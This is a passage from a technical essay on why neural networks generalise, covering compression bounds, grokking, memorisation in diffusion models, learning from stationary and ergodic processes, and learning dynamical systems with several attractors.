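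Older theorems also cover these cases, because they depend on the model that training actually finds and not on the size of the whole class. Suppose a trained model compresses to C bits. Ignoring a small term for the coding, the theorem Wilson uses states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + Δ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent training examples and Δ the range of the error. PAC-Bayes bounds are a related family that can be tighter because they cover a whole distribution of good models.

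Random labels are a good test of the bound. Storing one of ten random labels for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits. The second term is then about 1.07, and since error cannot exceed 100%, the bound correctly gives no guarantee. A network trained on true labels can be compressed much further. Wilson cites a bound showing, with at least 95% probability, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

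Language models have far more weights but also far more training data. A model with a billion weights stored at 4 bits each, trained on a trillion tokens, would have a second term of about 0.037Δ if the tokens were independent. Researchers have had to adapt the theorem because the tokens aren't independent and the usual measure of error for language models has no upper limit. Wilson reports that the adapted versions give informative bounds for models with billions of weights.

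These bounds concern average error at predicting text from the same distribution as the training text. They don't guarantee that a model's statements are true, that it will handle a particular prompt well, or that it will cope with a distribution shift. They also apply only after a model has been trained and compressed, and don't explain why training produced a compressible model. Sources disagree somewhat about how well the bounds match practice. Wilson says recent bounds get tighter as models grow, while infinitefaculty points to a compression paper whose bounds still favour models with fewer parameters, even though larger models generalise better.

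Sterkenburg and two fellow philosophers object more fundamentally to explanations based on simplicity. Classical theory proves that a simple class of models generalises, while newer explanations rely on the simplicity of a single model, such as small weights or a short description. They argue that no theorem connects such properties to generalisation, so calling them "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

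The compression bound only partly explains why training finds recurring structure instead of memorising examples. It holds for any weighting of the possible models chosen before seeing the data, even one that favours long descriptions. Favouring short descriptions gives useful bounds because models with short descriptions happen to fit real data well, which is a fact about the data that the theorem doesn't establish.

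### Grokking, where memorisation comes first

The linear model learns the shared feature before it memorises anything, but networks trained on small arithmetic problems can memorise first. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on part of a table of results and tested them on the rest. In one run on division modulo 97, trained on half the table, the network got almost all the training entries right within 1,000 steps but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the others. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

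Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (about 3,800). The network had fitted these after roughly 1,400 passes through the training data, but its error on the remaining pairs stayed high and fell sharply only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes.

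The finished network represents each number as an angle. For a frequency k it uses the angle 2πka/113 for the number a, and computes the cosine and sine of that angle. It does the same for b, then combines them using identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b. Adding 113 to the sum turns the angle through a whole number of circles, so sums that differ by 113 give the same values. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1, its maximum, when c is right. With one frequency, the runner-up would score 0.998, too close to 1 to separate the two answers reliably. The network used five frequencies, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

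This circuit formed gradually during the long period when the test error barely changed. Training included weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and the circuit needs smaller weights than a memorised table. The test error fell once weight decay had removed most of the memorised solution.

This limits the argument about gradients adding up. The linear model had its shared feature from the start, whereas this network had to build angles and their products before the rule could help with any example. Memorising a few thousand pairs was probably quicker. Grokking also occurs in linear models, according to work that Wilson cites.

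### Diffusion models, where memorisation comes last

Image generators tend to follow the opposite order, generalising before they memorise. An ideal diffusion model would copy its training images, and Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory explains how a network's architecture can prevent that. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that limiting training time can also prevent it, even in a network able to memorise.

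They trained convolutional networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and measured their quality. They counted a picture as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

For a network with 4 million weights, the quality of the generated faces peaked after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs there were. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training photograph, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and about 3 million for 10,000. Stopping between these two points produces good new faces and no copies. By these figures, with fewer than about 330 photographs, copying starts before quality peaks.

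The number of times a network sees each photograph can't fully explain when it starts copying. At 512 photographs per step, 300 steps per photograph in the set amounts to about 150,000 viewings of each, whatever the size of the set, so copying might simply begin after that many viewings. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using every photograph at every step, so that after the same number of steps all networks had seen each of their photographs equally often. Copying still began later with more photographs, in proportion to their number.

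They explain this by the smoothness of the function the network has to learn, which gives the direction from a noisy image towards a clean one. A smooth version of this function works for faces in general, but the version that fits the training photographs exactly is much more jagged at low noise, because it has to point towards one particular photograph or another. Networks generally learn smooth functions faster than jagged ones, a form of simplicity bias known as spectral bias. The researchers also analysed a simplified network with a fixed random first layer, for which they could calculate the learning speeds. Some components of the solution settle quickly, at a speed that doesn't depend on the number of training examples, while those responsible for memorisation take time proportional to that number.

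Doubling the network's width halved both times. Any given network also can't memorise a large enough training set, however long it trains, because it isn't expressive enough. The experiments used networks of only 1 to 16 million weights and plain gradient descent with momentum, while most diffusion models use a different training method called Adam. On artificial data, Adam produced the same two stages in far fewer steps. Commercial image generators do reproduce some of their training images, so the gap between the two times doesn't prevent all memorisation in practice.

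### Optimiser, architecture or data

Researchers disagree about whether generalisation comes mainly from the optimiser (the training method), the architecture or the data. The gradient argument gives the optimiser a large role, but Wilson doubts that it is necessary. He cites experiments in which gradient descent on the whole training set did nearly as well as the usual version on small random batches. Random batches therefore aren't essential, though both versions still follow gradients. A "guess and check" experiment provides stronger evidence. Researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low training error, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Good solutions must therefore greatly outnumber bad ones among the settings that fit the data. Nobody could train a large model this way, so the experiment doesn't show how much the optimiser contributes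 at scale.

If good solutions are that common, the architecture may be the reason, since it determines which function each setting of the weights produces. infinitefaculty describes work by Valle Pérez and colleagues showing that random weights are exponentially more likely to give a simple function than a complicated one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a fully connected network, which has no built-in locality or shared weights, fitted the training images perfectly but got only 52% of test images right, compared with 86% for a convolutional network of similar size.

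But architecture seems to matter less once there is enough data. Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers do about equally well on images given the same data, computing power and training recipe. Diffusion models with different architectures can even produce nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise. These results suggest that the data largely determine what the networks learn. The random-label experiment supports this too, since randomising the labels cut test accuracy from 86% to 10% with the same architecture and optimiser. No learner can generalise from completely arbitrary data, so when a network does generalise, its training data must contain some structure it can learn.

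Each of these experiments varies one factor while holding the others at values that already work. They show that data with recurring structure are necessary, and that the choice of architecture can make a difference of more than 30 percentage points on a data set of moderate size. The evidence that the optimiser matters is weaker, at least for reaching respectable performance on small problems. But I don't think any of these experiments can show which factor matters most, because the effect of each factor depends on the other two.

 

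Wilson and Simon's group also differ on what would count as an explanation. For Wilson, existing theorems already describe the supposedly mysterious behaviour, and deep networks differ from other models mainly in learning their own features and measures of similarity. Simon and colleagues accept that networks are biased towards simple functions, but they want to know how training produces that bias. They argue that a theory of this kind, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. It would predict the course of training and its average results, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Their evidence includes solvable cases, such as deep linear networks, and regularities that recur across very different models. They acknowledge that current understanding is primitive and that no general account yet covers networks that are both deep and nonlinear.

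### When the simple solution is the wrong one

Gradient descent favours patterns that recur in the training data, but these may not recur in use. Suppose the linear model has two shared features instead of one. The first is the animal's shape, which has the value +1 or −1 and whose sign always matches the label. The second is the photograph's background, whose sign also matches the label throughout training. The background is more conspicuous, so its value is +2 or −2. If we ignore the tiny private weights, training ends with a weight of 0.2 on the shape and 0.4 on the background, so the background contributes 0.8 of each prediction and the shape only 0.2.

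This model is simple, fits every training example and will do well on new photographs from the same source. If the animals appear against the opposite backgrounds, its predictions become 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 times the correct label, so it misclassifies every photograph.

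## Learning from a single history: stationarity, ergodicity and dependence

Compression bounds, like most guarantees in learning theory, assume that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Most real records are instead a single history, such as that of the Earth's weather or a country's economy, in which values on neighbouring days are closely related. Nobody can rerun that history to get a second sample, so a model trained on it can generalise only as far as the past is informative about the future.

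### Stationary, ergodic and mixing processes

Let X₁, X₂, … be the successive values of a process, where each value may be one number or a whole weather map. The process is stationary if its statistics do not change over time. This means that, for every k and t, the block (X₁, …, Xₖ) has the same joint distribution as (Xₜ₊₁, …, Xₜ₊ₖ). The values may still depend strongly on one another.

A stationary process is ergodic if one long history shows the same statistics as the whole set of possible histories. The formal definition uses invariant events, such as "the long-run share of heads is 0.9", which stay true or false however far we shift the history in time. In an ergodic process, every invariant event has probability 0 or 1, so no permanent feature distinguishes one history from another. Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling*,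 give an equivalent definition. For any events A and B that each concern a few successive values,

(1/n) Σ P(A happens now and B happens i steps later) → P(A) P(B)

as n grows, where the sum runs over gaps i from 0 to n − 1. The present and the future therefore become independent on average over all gaps.

Mixing is stronger than ergodicity because dependence between past and future must fade as the gap between them grows, not only on average over gaps. Learning theorists often use β-mixing. Its coefficient β(k) is roughly the expected distance between the probabilities of events at least k steps ahead calculated with and without knowledge of the past (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013, *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions*). The process is β-mixing if β(k) → 0 as k grows.

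A frictionless pendulum can be ergodic without mixing. Suppose a camera starts filming it at a random moment, and the time between frames is an irrational fraction of the period. If the weight always swings out to 8 degrees, the process is ergodic, because a long film shows each part of the swing in proportion to the time the weight spends there. It does not mix, because the first two frames determine where the weight will be a million frames later. If someone picks the size of the swing at random before filming, the process is still stationary but no longer ergodic, because each film shows only one size.

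In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that, in a stationary ergodic process,

(1/n) Σ f(Xₜ) → E[f(X)]

with probability 1, for any function f with a finite expected value. If f is the error of a fixed model, its average over one long history approaches the model's expected error. This justifies estimating probabilities, correlations and error rates from a single record. The theorem does not specify how long the record must be, and it does not make the next value predictable.

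### A coin drawn once

Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one with a heads probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Someone draws one coin at random and tosses it forever. This process is stationary, and before the draw every toss has a heads probability of 0.5. But it isn't ergodic, because the share of heads in a single history approaches 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the coin drawn, not 0.5.

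A short record is enough to identify the coin. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 coin by nine and each tail divides them by nine, so nine heads and one tail give odds of 9⁸, or about 43 million to one. After that, we can predict tosses as well as someone who knew the coin's type from the start, though calling heads every time will still be wrong on 10% of them.

The record is of almost no use for predicting the next coin out of the box. Any two tosses of the drawn coin have a correlation of 0.64, however far apart they are. Even an endless record therefore estimates the overall probability of 0.5 only as well as about 1.6 independent tosses, each with a freshly drawn coin.

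Shalizi and Kontorovich argue that a learner should care about the future of the history that supplied its training data, not other histories that might have happened. With this goal, a guarantee that holds for each coin separately also holds for the coin from the box, with no extra data, because if the chance of a bad estimate is at most δ for each coin, it is at most δ overall. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) shows that predictions for such processes also become arbitrarily close, in most periods, to those of an observer who knows the true component.

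A lack of ergodicity therefore does no harm when we predict more of the history a model learned from, but it is a serious problem when we apply the model to a different history. For example, a model of one patient's heartbeat may fail on a second patient, and a model of a physical system may fail on a run that settles into a different attractor.

### Convergence without a rate

Birkhoff's theorem applies to a function chosen in advance, but training selects a model using the data, and that model may fit well by luck. A useful guarantee must therefore cover all the candidate models at once. Adams and Nobel proved one for countable families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family can label in every possible way. For every stationary ergodic process, the largest gap between observed frequencies and true probabilities across the family shrinks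 to zero with probability 1 as the sample grows. A network stored on a computer has finitely many settings, so its classifiers meet both conditions.

The theorem gives no rate, because convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Suppose that before each toss there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone swaps the coin for one of the other kind. This process is ergodic, and its share of heads eventually approaches 0.5. But about 99% of records of 10,000 tosses contain no swap, so they look like records of a coin drawn once and kept. A model trained on a record of mostly heads would still predict heads after a swap, although most tosses would then come up tails until the next swap, on average a million tosses later. In practice, whether the record is long compared with the time between swaps matters more than whether the process is ergodic.

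### Effective sample size

To get a rate, we need to know how quickly the dependence fades. *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models* (2011) explains that a time series contains less information than its number of data points suggests, because earlier values partly predict later ones. The effective sample size corrects for this.

A first-order autoregression shows how large the correction can be. Each value is r times the previous one plus fresh independent noise, so values k steps apart have a correlation of rᵏ. If σ² is the variance of one value, the average of n values has a variance of about

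(σ²/n)(1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = (σ²/n)(1 + r)/(1 − r)

The mean of m independent observations has variance σ²/m, so for estimating the mean, the record is equivalent to n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent observations. With r = 0.9 and n = 10,000, this is 10,000 × 0.1/1.9, or about 526. The standard error of the mean is then 4.4% of σ, compared with 1% if all 10,000 observations were independent.

This formula covers only the mean. For general learning problems, Bin Yu introduced a method in 1994 that divides the record into blocks. Suppose a process switches between two states with probability 0.05 at each step, so neighbouring values again have a correlation of 0.9 and β(k) is 0.9ᵏ/2. We can divide 10,000 observations into 100 blocks of 100 and keep every second block. The 50 remaining blocks are nearly independent because of the long gaps between them. By Yu's result, as Shalizi and Kontorovich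 state it, treating them as independent changes the probability of any event by at most 49 × β(100), or about 0.0007. Guarantees for independent data then apply, with the 50 blocks as the sample.

Recent work makes such corrections more precise. *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data* (2025) recovers the usual error rate for independent data, √(log n / n), with n replaced by the effective sample size. If the dependence fades exponentially, the bound in *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (2026) implies that the effective sample size grows at least in proportion to n/log n, so a longer record keeps helping. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) calculates the effective sample size from the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one.

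Blocking often underestimates the effective sample size. For estimating its mean, the two-state record is worth 526 independent observations, rather than the 50 that blocking gives. In *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024) point out that dividing the sample size by the block length reflects the worst case, where every data point is repeated consecutively for the length of a block.

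### A fixed rule in a drifting series

The dependence that makes the mean of an autoregression harder to estimate makes r easier to estimate. For a long record, the standard error of r is about √((1 − r²)/n):

| r | Independent observations equivalent to 10,000, for the mean | Standard error of r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 3,333 | 0.0087 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 0.0044 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.0014 |

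When r is large, past noise accumulates and the values spread widely compared with the fresh noise at each step. This makes it easier to see how each value depends on the one before.

At r = 1 the series is a random walk. It isn't stationary, because its variance keeps growing, and it has no long-run mean to estimate. In *Learning Without Mixing*, Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) proved that ordinary least squares can still estimate r from a single record. The error falls in proportion to 1/T for T observations, compared with √((1 − r)/T) for a stable series. With 10,000 observations, the error is of the order of one in 10,000 for a random walk and one in 100 for a series with no correlation. Estimation is possible because the learner needs only the rule linking each value to the next, which stays fixed even as the series drifts without limit.

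This learner started with the correct assumption that the rule was linear. A learner that averages what followed similar past values would have nothing to average when the walk reached a new range. Even with the exact rule, a forecast 100 steps ahead typically has ten times the error of a forecast one step ahead. In systems with many variables, the bound that Simchowitz and colleagues proved depends on the direction in which noise moves the system least. Even a long record can therefore give a poor estimate of the effect of a combination of variables that hardly varies.

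*Learning with little mixing* (Ziemann and Tu, 2022) extended this beyond linear systems. Under certain conditions, least squares on dependent data matches the rate for independent data after an initial period. The family of models must contain the true rule, and the remaining noise must average zero whatever the past. Ziemann and colleagues later showed that many model families need not contain the true rule, but they assumed a stationary process that mixes fast enough. In their result, slow mixing directly affects only terms that shrink faster than the main error. The main error depends on how the noise left over by the best available model is correlated over time.

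This explains why the table's columns differ. If we predict every value by the mean, neighbouring errors have the same correlation as the series, so 10,000 observations are equivalent to only 526 independent ones when r is 0.9. If we instead predict each value from the one before, the remaining errors are independent and the effective sample size is not reduced. Both the data and the regularities the model leaves out therefore determine how much dependence reduces the effective sample size.

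### Which processes permit learning at all

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asked which processes make learning possible, without assuming stationarity. The learner sees n inputs with their correct labels, then has to label all future inputs. Learning succeeds if the learner's long-run average error approaches zero as n grows, whatever fixed rule determines the labels.

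Hanneke proved that some learner can do this if and only if the process meets one condition, which has several equivalent forms. In one of them, however we divide the possible inputs into countably many separate cells, the share of future inputs that fall in cells absent from the training record must approach zero as the record grows. This is a very general version of the coverage requirement. If the share stays above zero, the rule could assign any labels to the unvisited cells, and for some rules the learner will keep getting many of those labels wrong.

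A process that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on fails the condition, because every input is new. Every stationary process meets it, whether or not it is ergodic, so stationarity is sufficient for learning in this sense, but it isn't necessary. One of Hanneke's examples alternates between two values in runs, each about twice as long as everything before it. The share of the first value keeps swinging from below a third to above two thirds, but learning is still possible because the learner only has to remember two labels.

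Hanneke constructed a process that permits learning but on which the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training input, fails. When the inputs range over a continuum, no learner that stops adapting after training can succeed on every learnable process, but Hanneke found a learner that does by continuing to adapt to new inputs without seeing their labels. If the learner also receives the correct label after each prediction, more processes permit learning. For errors of limited size, Blanchard's *Universal Online Learning* (2022) identified exactly which processes permit learning in this setting and gave a variant of the nearest-neighbour rule that succeeds on all of them.

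The counter fails only because the learner must handle every possible rule. If we know that the label is always c times the input, one example is enough to find c. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) studies which processes permit learning when the rule belongs to a restricted class. The estimate of r for a random walk also relied on restricting the rules to linear ones.

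Hanneke's results concern the limit of unlimited data. They assume noiseless labels and a fixed labelling rule, so they cover changes in the inputs but not concept shift. Hanneke also showed that when there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process permits learning, even with ever more data. We have to assume that it does, or justify this from other knowledge of the process.

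### Does AI work only on ergodic problems?

In Mind Matters' *The Secret Ingredient for AI*, the engineer Robert Marks argues that practitioners should check whether a problem is "ergodic" before applying deep learning. He uses the word to mean that the training data must characterise similar unseen data. He classes board games, electricity demand and credit fraud as ergodic, and battlefields, roulette, coin flips and invention as non-ergodic.

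The claim is largely right in this loose sense, though it nearly restates what generalisation requires. It is wrong if "ergodic" has its mathematical meaning.

Fair roulette is stationary, ergodic and mixing, because the spins are independent and follow the same probabilities. Marks accepts in a note that coin flipping is "mean ergodic" but denies that it is "AI ergodic". Yet a model trained on enough spins will learn that all pockets are equally likely, which will also be true of future spins, so roulette should count as ergodic by his own definition. The model generalises, but it can't beat chance because past spins contain no information about the next one.

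Mathematical ergodicity isn't necessary either. A model can learn to predict the flips of a coin drawn once from a set of coins with different biases, although that process isn't ergodic. It can also learn the rule of a random walk, which isn't stationary. When a program learns a board game by playing against itself, it reaches different kinds of position as it improves, so the record of its games need not be stationary. Marks's own observation that the game and its rules remain static better explains why learning works there.

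His account of electricity demand also includes an exception, the jump on Thanksgiving, when many American households turn on their ovens at about the same time. He attributes the difficulty of forecasting this jump to a lack of training data. Ten years of daily records contain about 3,650 days but only ten Thanksgivings. The shortage would remain even if people's habits never changed, so it is a problem of coverage.

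Battlefields and inventions may well involve new situations or changed rules, but Marks offers no measurements showing that they are non-ergodic in the mathematical sense. A finite record could not settle this by itself, because the coin drawn once and the coin that someone swaps every million tosses usually produce indistinguishable records. A model's success or failure on new data shows whether its training data were informative about those cases, so it tests only the loose claim.

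## Physical systems with one regime or several

Many physical systems have several regimes, and researchers can use one long record to estimate a system's long-run statistics only for the regime it was in. They can use simulations to test what a model learns about the other regimes, by training it on one regime and comparing its predictions with the true equations in the others.

The state space of a system is the set of all states it could be in. For the pendulum, this is a plane with the angle on one axis and the angular velocity on the other, and each swing traces a curve, called a trajectory, through it. With friction, every swing dies down until the weight hangs still. That resting state is an attractor, a set of states that the system settles into and never leaves. An attractor can also be a closed loop that the system goes round forever, or an endlessly irregular path. An attractor's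 basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it.

The Duffing oscillator has two attractors. It behaves like a weight sliding with friction along a track with two dips. If x is the weight's position and v its velocity, then

acceleration = −0.5v + x − 0.1x³

The first term is friction, and the other two are the force from the track. That force is zero at the top of the hump between the dips (x = 0) and at the bottom of each dip (x ≈ ±3.16). Almost every starting state leads to one dip or the other.

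The occupation measure of a trajectory is the share of time it spends in each part of state space. If the weight takes 20 seconds to settle and we watch it for 2,000, at least 99% of its occupation measure lies at the bottom of one dip, and which dip depends on the starting state. A system with more than one attractor is multistable, and any single history shows only one of the system's long-run behaviours. The same equation governs both dips, so moving from one basin to the other is a covariate shift.

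### Why one chaotic attractor is learnable

In a chaotic system, small differences between states grow exponentially, on average by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each Lyapunov time. An error one millionth the size of the attractor therefore grows to the size of the attractor in about 14 Lyapunov times. Measuring the starting state ten times as precisely extends the forecast by only 2.3 Lyapunov times.

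A trajectory on a chaotic attractor never returns to exactly the same state. If it did, it would repeat in a cycle, because the rule is fixed. But it often comes close to earlier states. The best-known example, the Lorenz system, has three variables and an attractor with a dimension of about 2.06, so halving the typical distance between neighbouring recorded states takes only about four times as much data. The rule is smooth, so a recorded state shows roughly what happens at any state near it. By the ergodic theorem, one long trajectory also visits each part of the attractor as often as future trajectories will. New states on the attractor are therefore in-distribution.

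A good model of such a system will eventually diverge from the true trajectory, but it can still produce the right occupation measure. Its forecasts then have the right kinds of event in the right proportions, but at the wrong times. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) therefore judge models by their occupation measures. They run the model and the true system for a long time from the same starting state, measure the distance between the two occupation measures, and average this distance over many starting states. They avoid squared prediction error because it becomes large even for a perfect model with a tiny error in its starting state.

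By this standard, current methods do very well on chaotic systems with one attractor, even when the training trajectories are short. Their success on systems with several attractors is harder to judge. Only three of the 59 papers on learning dynamical systems from data that Göring and colleagues surveyed used explicitly multistable systems. Göring and colleagues also proved that when a model misses an attractor, its error is proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. The Duffing oscillator's two basins are mirror images, so a model that misses one attractor is wrong about where half of all starting states end up.

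### What one trajectory determines when the terms are known

Suppose the Duffing weight's acceleration is known to be a sum of terms from a fixed list, or library, such as the ten terms 1, x, v, x², xv and so on up to third powers. The learner then only has to find ten coefficients. SINDy does this by regression, favouring solutions in which most coefficients are zero. One trajectory into the left-hand dip supplies thousands of measurements, plenty to find the values −0.5, 1 and −0.1 and eliminate the other seven terms. The resulting formula holds everywhere. Setting its force to zero gives the right-hand dip at x = 3.16, although no training trajectory ended there.

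Göring and colleagues proved that, if the library contains the right terms, one trajectory from one basin is enough to determine the whole system, unless that trajectory satisfies an algebraic equation in the library's terms.

A frictionless weight on a spring shows why the exception matters. In suitable units, its position and velocity always satisfy x² + v² = 1. A learner can add any multiple of x² + v² − 1 to its formula without changing the fit, because this expression is zero at every data point. It isn't zero away from that circle, so the formulas give different predictions for swings of any other size. Göring and colleagues give a quick numerical test for equations like this. For this circle and a library of terms up to third order, the test finds three independent ones. Using a different trajectory or a smaller library can remove the ambiguity, and preferring formulas with few terms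 often does too. A different trajectory won't help with the spring, because each one lies on its own circle.

The theorem also assumes exact data. If the measurements are noisy and the weight moves only slightly around the bottom of one dip, the cubic term is as hard to detect as Bernoulli's correction was in small pendulum swings.

A model built from a library that lacks the right terms can fit the data well in one region and still predict wrongly elsewhere. Near the left dip, the force from the track is almost exactly −2(x + 3.16), so a learner without the cubic term could settle on this formula. At the bottom of the right dip, the formula gives a force of −12.6 where the true force is zero, so the learner would predict that a weight resting there accelerates to the left. Polynomial libraries suit many textbook systems, but Göring and colleagues doubt that they suit the climate or the brain,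 where nobody knows the right terms.

### What one basin leaves open when they are not

Researchers who don't know the terms usually turn to neural networks, which can approximate almost any smooth rule. Göring and colleagues proved that, for models this flexible, infinitely many rules fit the observed basin perfectly but have a substantial error on the unobserved one.

One way to construct such a rule is to add a force to the true Duffing equation that is zero throughout the left basin and grows smoothly inside the right one. Trajectories that start in the left basin never leave it, so the added force never affects them. The altered rule therefore fits every possible observation from the left basin, however strong the force is in the right one. All of these rules have the same training error, so no measure of fit can distinguish them.

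This also explains why more data from the same basin may not help. In one experiment, Göring and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of data from one basin, and the error over the whole state space stayed high. When the data came from both basins, the error fell quickly as they added more.

The theorem shows only that success in the unobserved basin is not guaranteed. Some of the rules that fit the observed basin are also correct in the other one, and a learner with a suitable inductive bias might find one of them.

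### Networks trained on one dip

The networks that Göring and colleagues tested did not. They trained three kinds of model on four Duffing trajectories from one basin:

- a recurrent network, which computes each state from the previous one
- a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network gives the rate of change
- a reservoir computer, which feeds the data through a fixed random network and fits only the output weights

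Each kind of model was trained 50 times. The models reproduced trajectories in the observed basin but failed to generalise to the other. The same architectures learned both basins accurately when the training data covered both, so they were flexible enough to represent the whole system.

The researchers then tested whether training would at least preserve a correct solution. They took 20 recurrent networks that had learned both basins correctly and retrained each 20 times on data from only the first basin. The error on the first basin hardly changed, while the error on the second rose about 20-fold. They found the same kind of forgetting in a system with two chaotic attractors and in a six-variable model of the atmosphere.

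The curvature of the training error around the correct solution is part of the explanation. With data from both basins, the error curved upwards in about 172 of roughly 500 independent directions in weight space and was flat in about 182. Without the second basin's data, it curved upwards in only about 103 and was flat in about 311. The remaining data did not constrain the weights along the flat directions, so the weights could drift away from values that only the second basin required.

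Simplicity bias made the problem worse. With the small random weights that researchers normally start from, every untrained network had only one attractor, a resting point. Larger starting weights gave more varied behaviour, but those networks were almost impossible to train. When a network starts with one attractor and its data cover only one, training does little to produce a second.

### Wide-ranging data from one basin

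Norton, Zhang and Girvan (*Learning Beyond Experience*, 2025) obtained the opposite result on the same oscillator with the same coefficients. They trained small, 75-unit reservoir computers on ten trajectories that all ended in the left-hand dip. The models received only the weight's position, not its velocity. In each test, the researchers gave the model the first ten observations of a new trajectory and had it predict the rest. When the training trajectories started from a wide range of states, the models found the right-hand dip and usually predicted correctly which dip a new trajectory would end in. Most errors occurred near the boundary between the basins, where a tiny difference decides the outcome.

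The range of the training starts made the difference. Norton and colleagues drew starting positions and velocities from a square centred on the hump, kept those that led to the left dip, and tested on starts up to 10 units out in each direction:

| Training starts reach out to | Result on both basins |
|---|---|
| 10 | right dip found, errors mainly near the boundary |
| 8 or 6 | right dip found, many errors for distant starts |
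| 4 | right dip missing, false attractor near x = 1.11 |

Adding trajectories from a narrow range of starting points did not solve the problem. When the starting points extended to about 7 units or more, models trained on one basin did as well as models trained on both.

The shape of the basins probably explains much of this. A weight released at rest from x = 10 crosses the hump several times before friction traps it in one dip, so a trajectory that ends in the left dip may have passed through the right one at speed. Because the force from the track depends only on position, such trajectories contain a good deal of information about the force in both dips, even though they come from one basin. The extra force in the earlier counterexample would have to fit into the gaps between these trajectories, and a learner that prefers smooth or small solutions would not add it.

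The two studies may not conflict. Göring and colleagues tested starting points in a region with an area of 40 square units, while the square extending 4 units in each direction, where the reservoir computers failed, has an area of 64. If the four training trajectories also began inside the smaller region, Norton and colleagues would have expected the failure. The studies also differed in the amount of data, the fitting method and the number of initial observations, so range may not be the only cause.

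A harder test used an iron bob swinging above three magnets. The system's basins of attraction are so finely interleaved that their boundaries look almost fractal. Norton and colleagues trained a reservoir computer with 2,500 units on 100 trajectories that all ended at one magnet. It predicted the correct magnet for 67% of new starts, against 47% for guessing the magnet nearest to the bob at the end of the initial observations. Only 9 of 90,000 predictions settled somewhere with no real attractor. But the model got the type of attractor wrong near one of the two unobserved magnets, where it predicted that the bob would circle forever instead of coming to rest.

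### Models pretrained on many systems

All these models learn one system at a time. A pretrained model instead trains on many time series. It is then given a context, which is a stretch of recorded values from a new system, and predicts the values that follow without any change to its weights.

In *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested Chronos, a family of general time-series models whose training data contained no simulated dynamical systems, on 135 chaotic systems with 20 starting states each. Given 512 points of context (about 17 Lyapunov times), the models had to forecast the next 300 points (10 Lyapunov times). The three largest versions stayed accurate for up to about one Lyapunov time, longer than four of the five models trained specifically on the same 512 points, although specialised models can predict further with more data. After the point forecasts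 failed, the larger versions still reproduced the shape of the attractor fairly well. In the Lorenz system, however, a context that began elsewhere on the same attractor could make the forecast much worse.

Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, trained a forecasting model with 21 million parameters only on simulated chaotic systems. They generated about 20,000 systems from 129 known ones by picking two at a time, slightly changing the coefficients of each and letting one drive the other. They kept a new system only if it passed several tests for chaos. To test the model on unfamiliar systems, they kept 20 of the 129, and all systems derived from them, out of training. Panda's forecasts were more accurate than those of several general models, some of them much larger, on about 9,300 systems derived from these 20. Its forecasts were also competitive on laboratory recordings, including those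 of electronic circuits and a worm's movements.

The test systems were new to Panda, but they came from the same breeding procedure as the training systems, and the researchers chose the excluded founders at random. If we treat each system as one example, the test measures something close to in-distribution generalisation. The laboratory recordings are a stronger test of whether the model works beyond bred equations.

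In *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025) built DynaMix, a far smaller model, from several recurrent networks with about 10,000 parameters in total. At each step, the model compares its current state with the context to set the weight of each network. They trained it on 34 systems and tested it on 54 others, running each forecast for 10,000 steps. DynaMix matched the long-run statistics better than every pretrained model in the comparison, including Chronos and Panda, and its ten-step forecasts were about as good as the best of theirs.

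| Model | Parameters | Training data | Test on new systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 8 to 710 million | about 100 billion observations of many kinds | 135 |
| Panda | 21 million | about 20,000 bred chaotic systems | about 9,300 |
| DynaMix | about 10,000 | 34 chaotic or cyclic systems | 54 |

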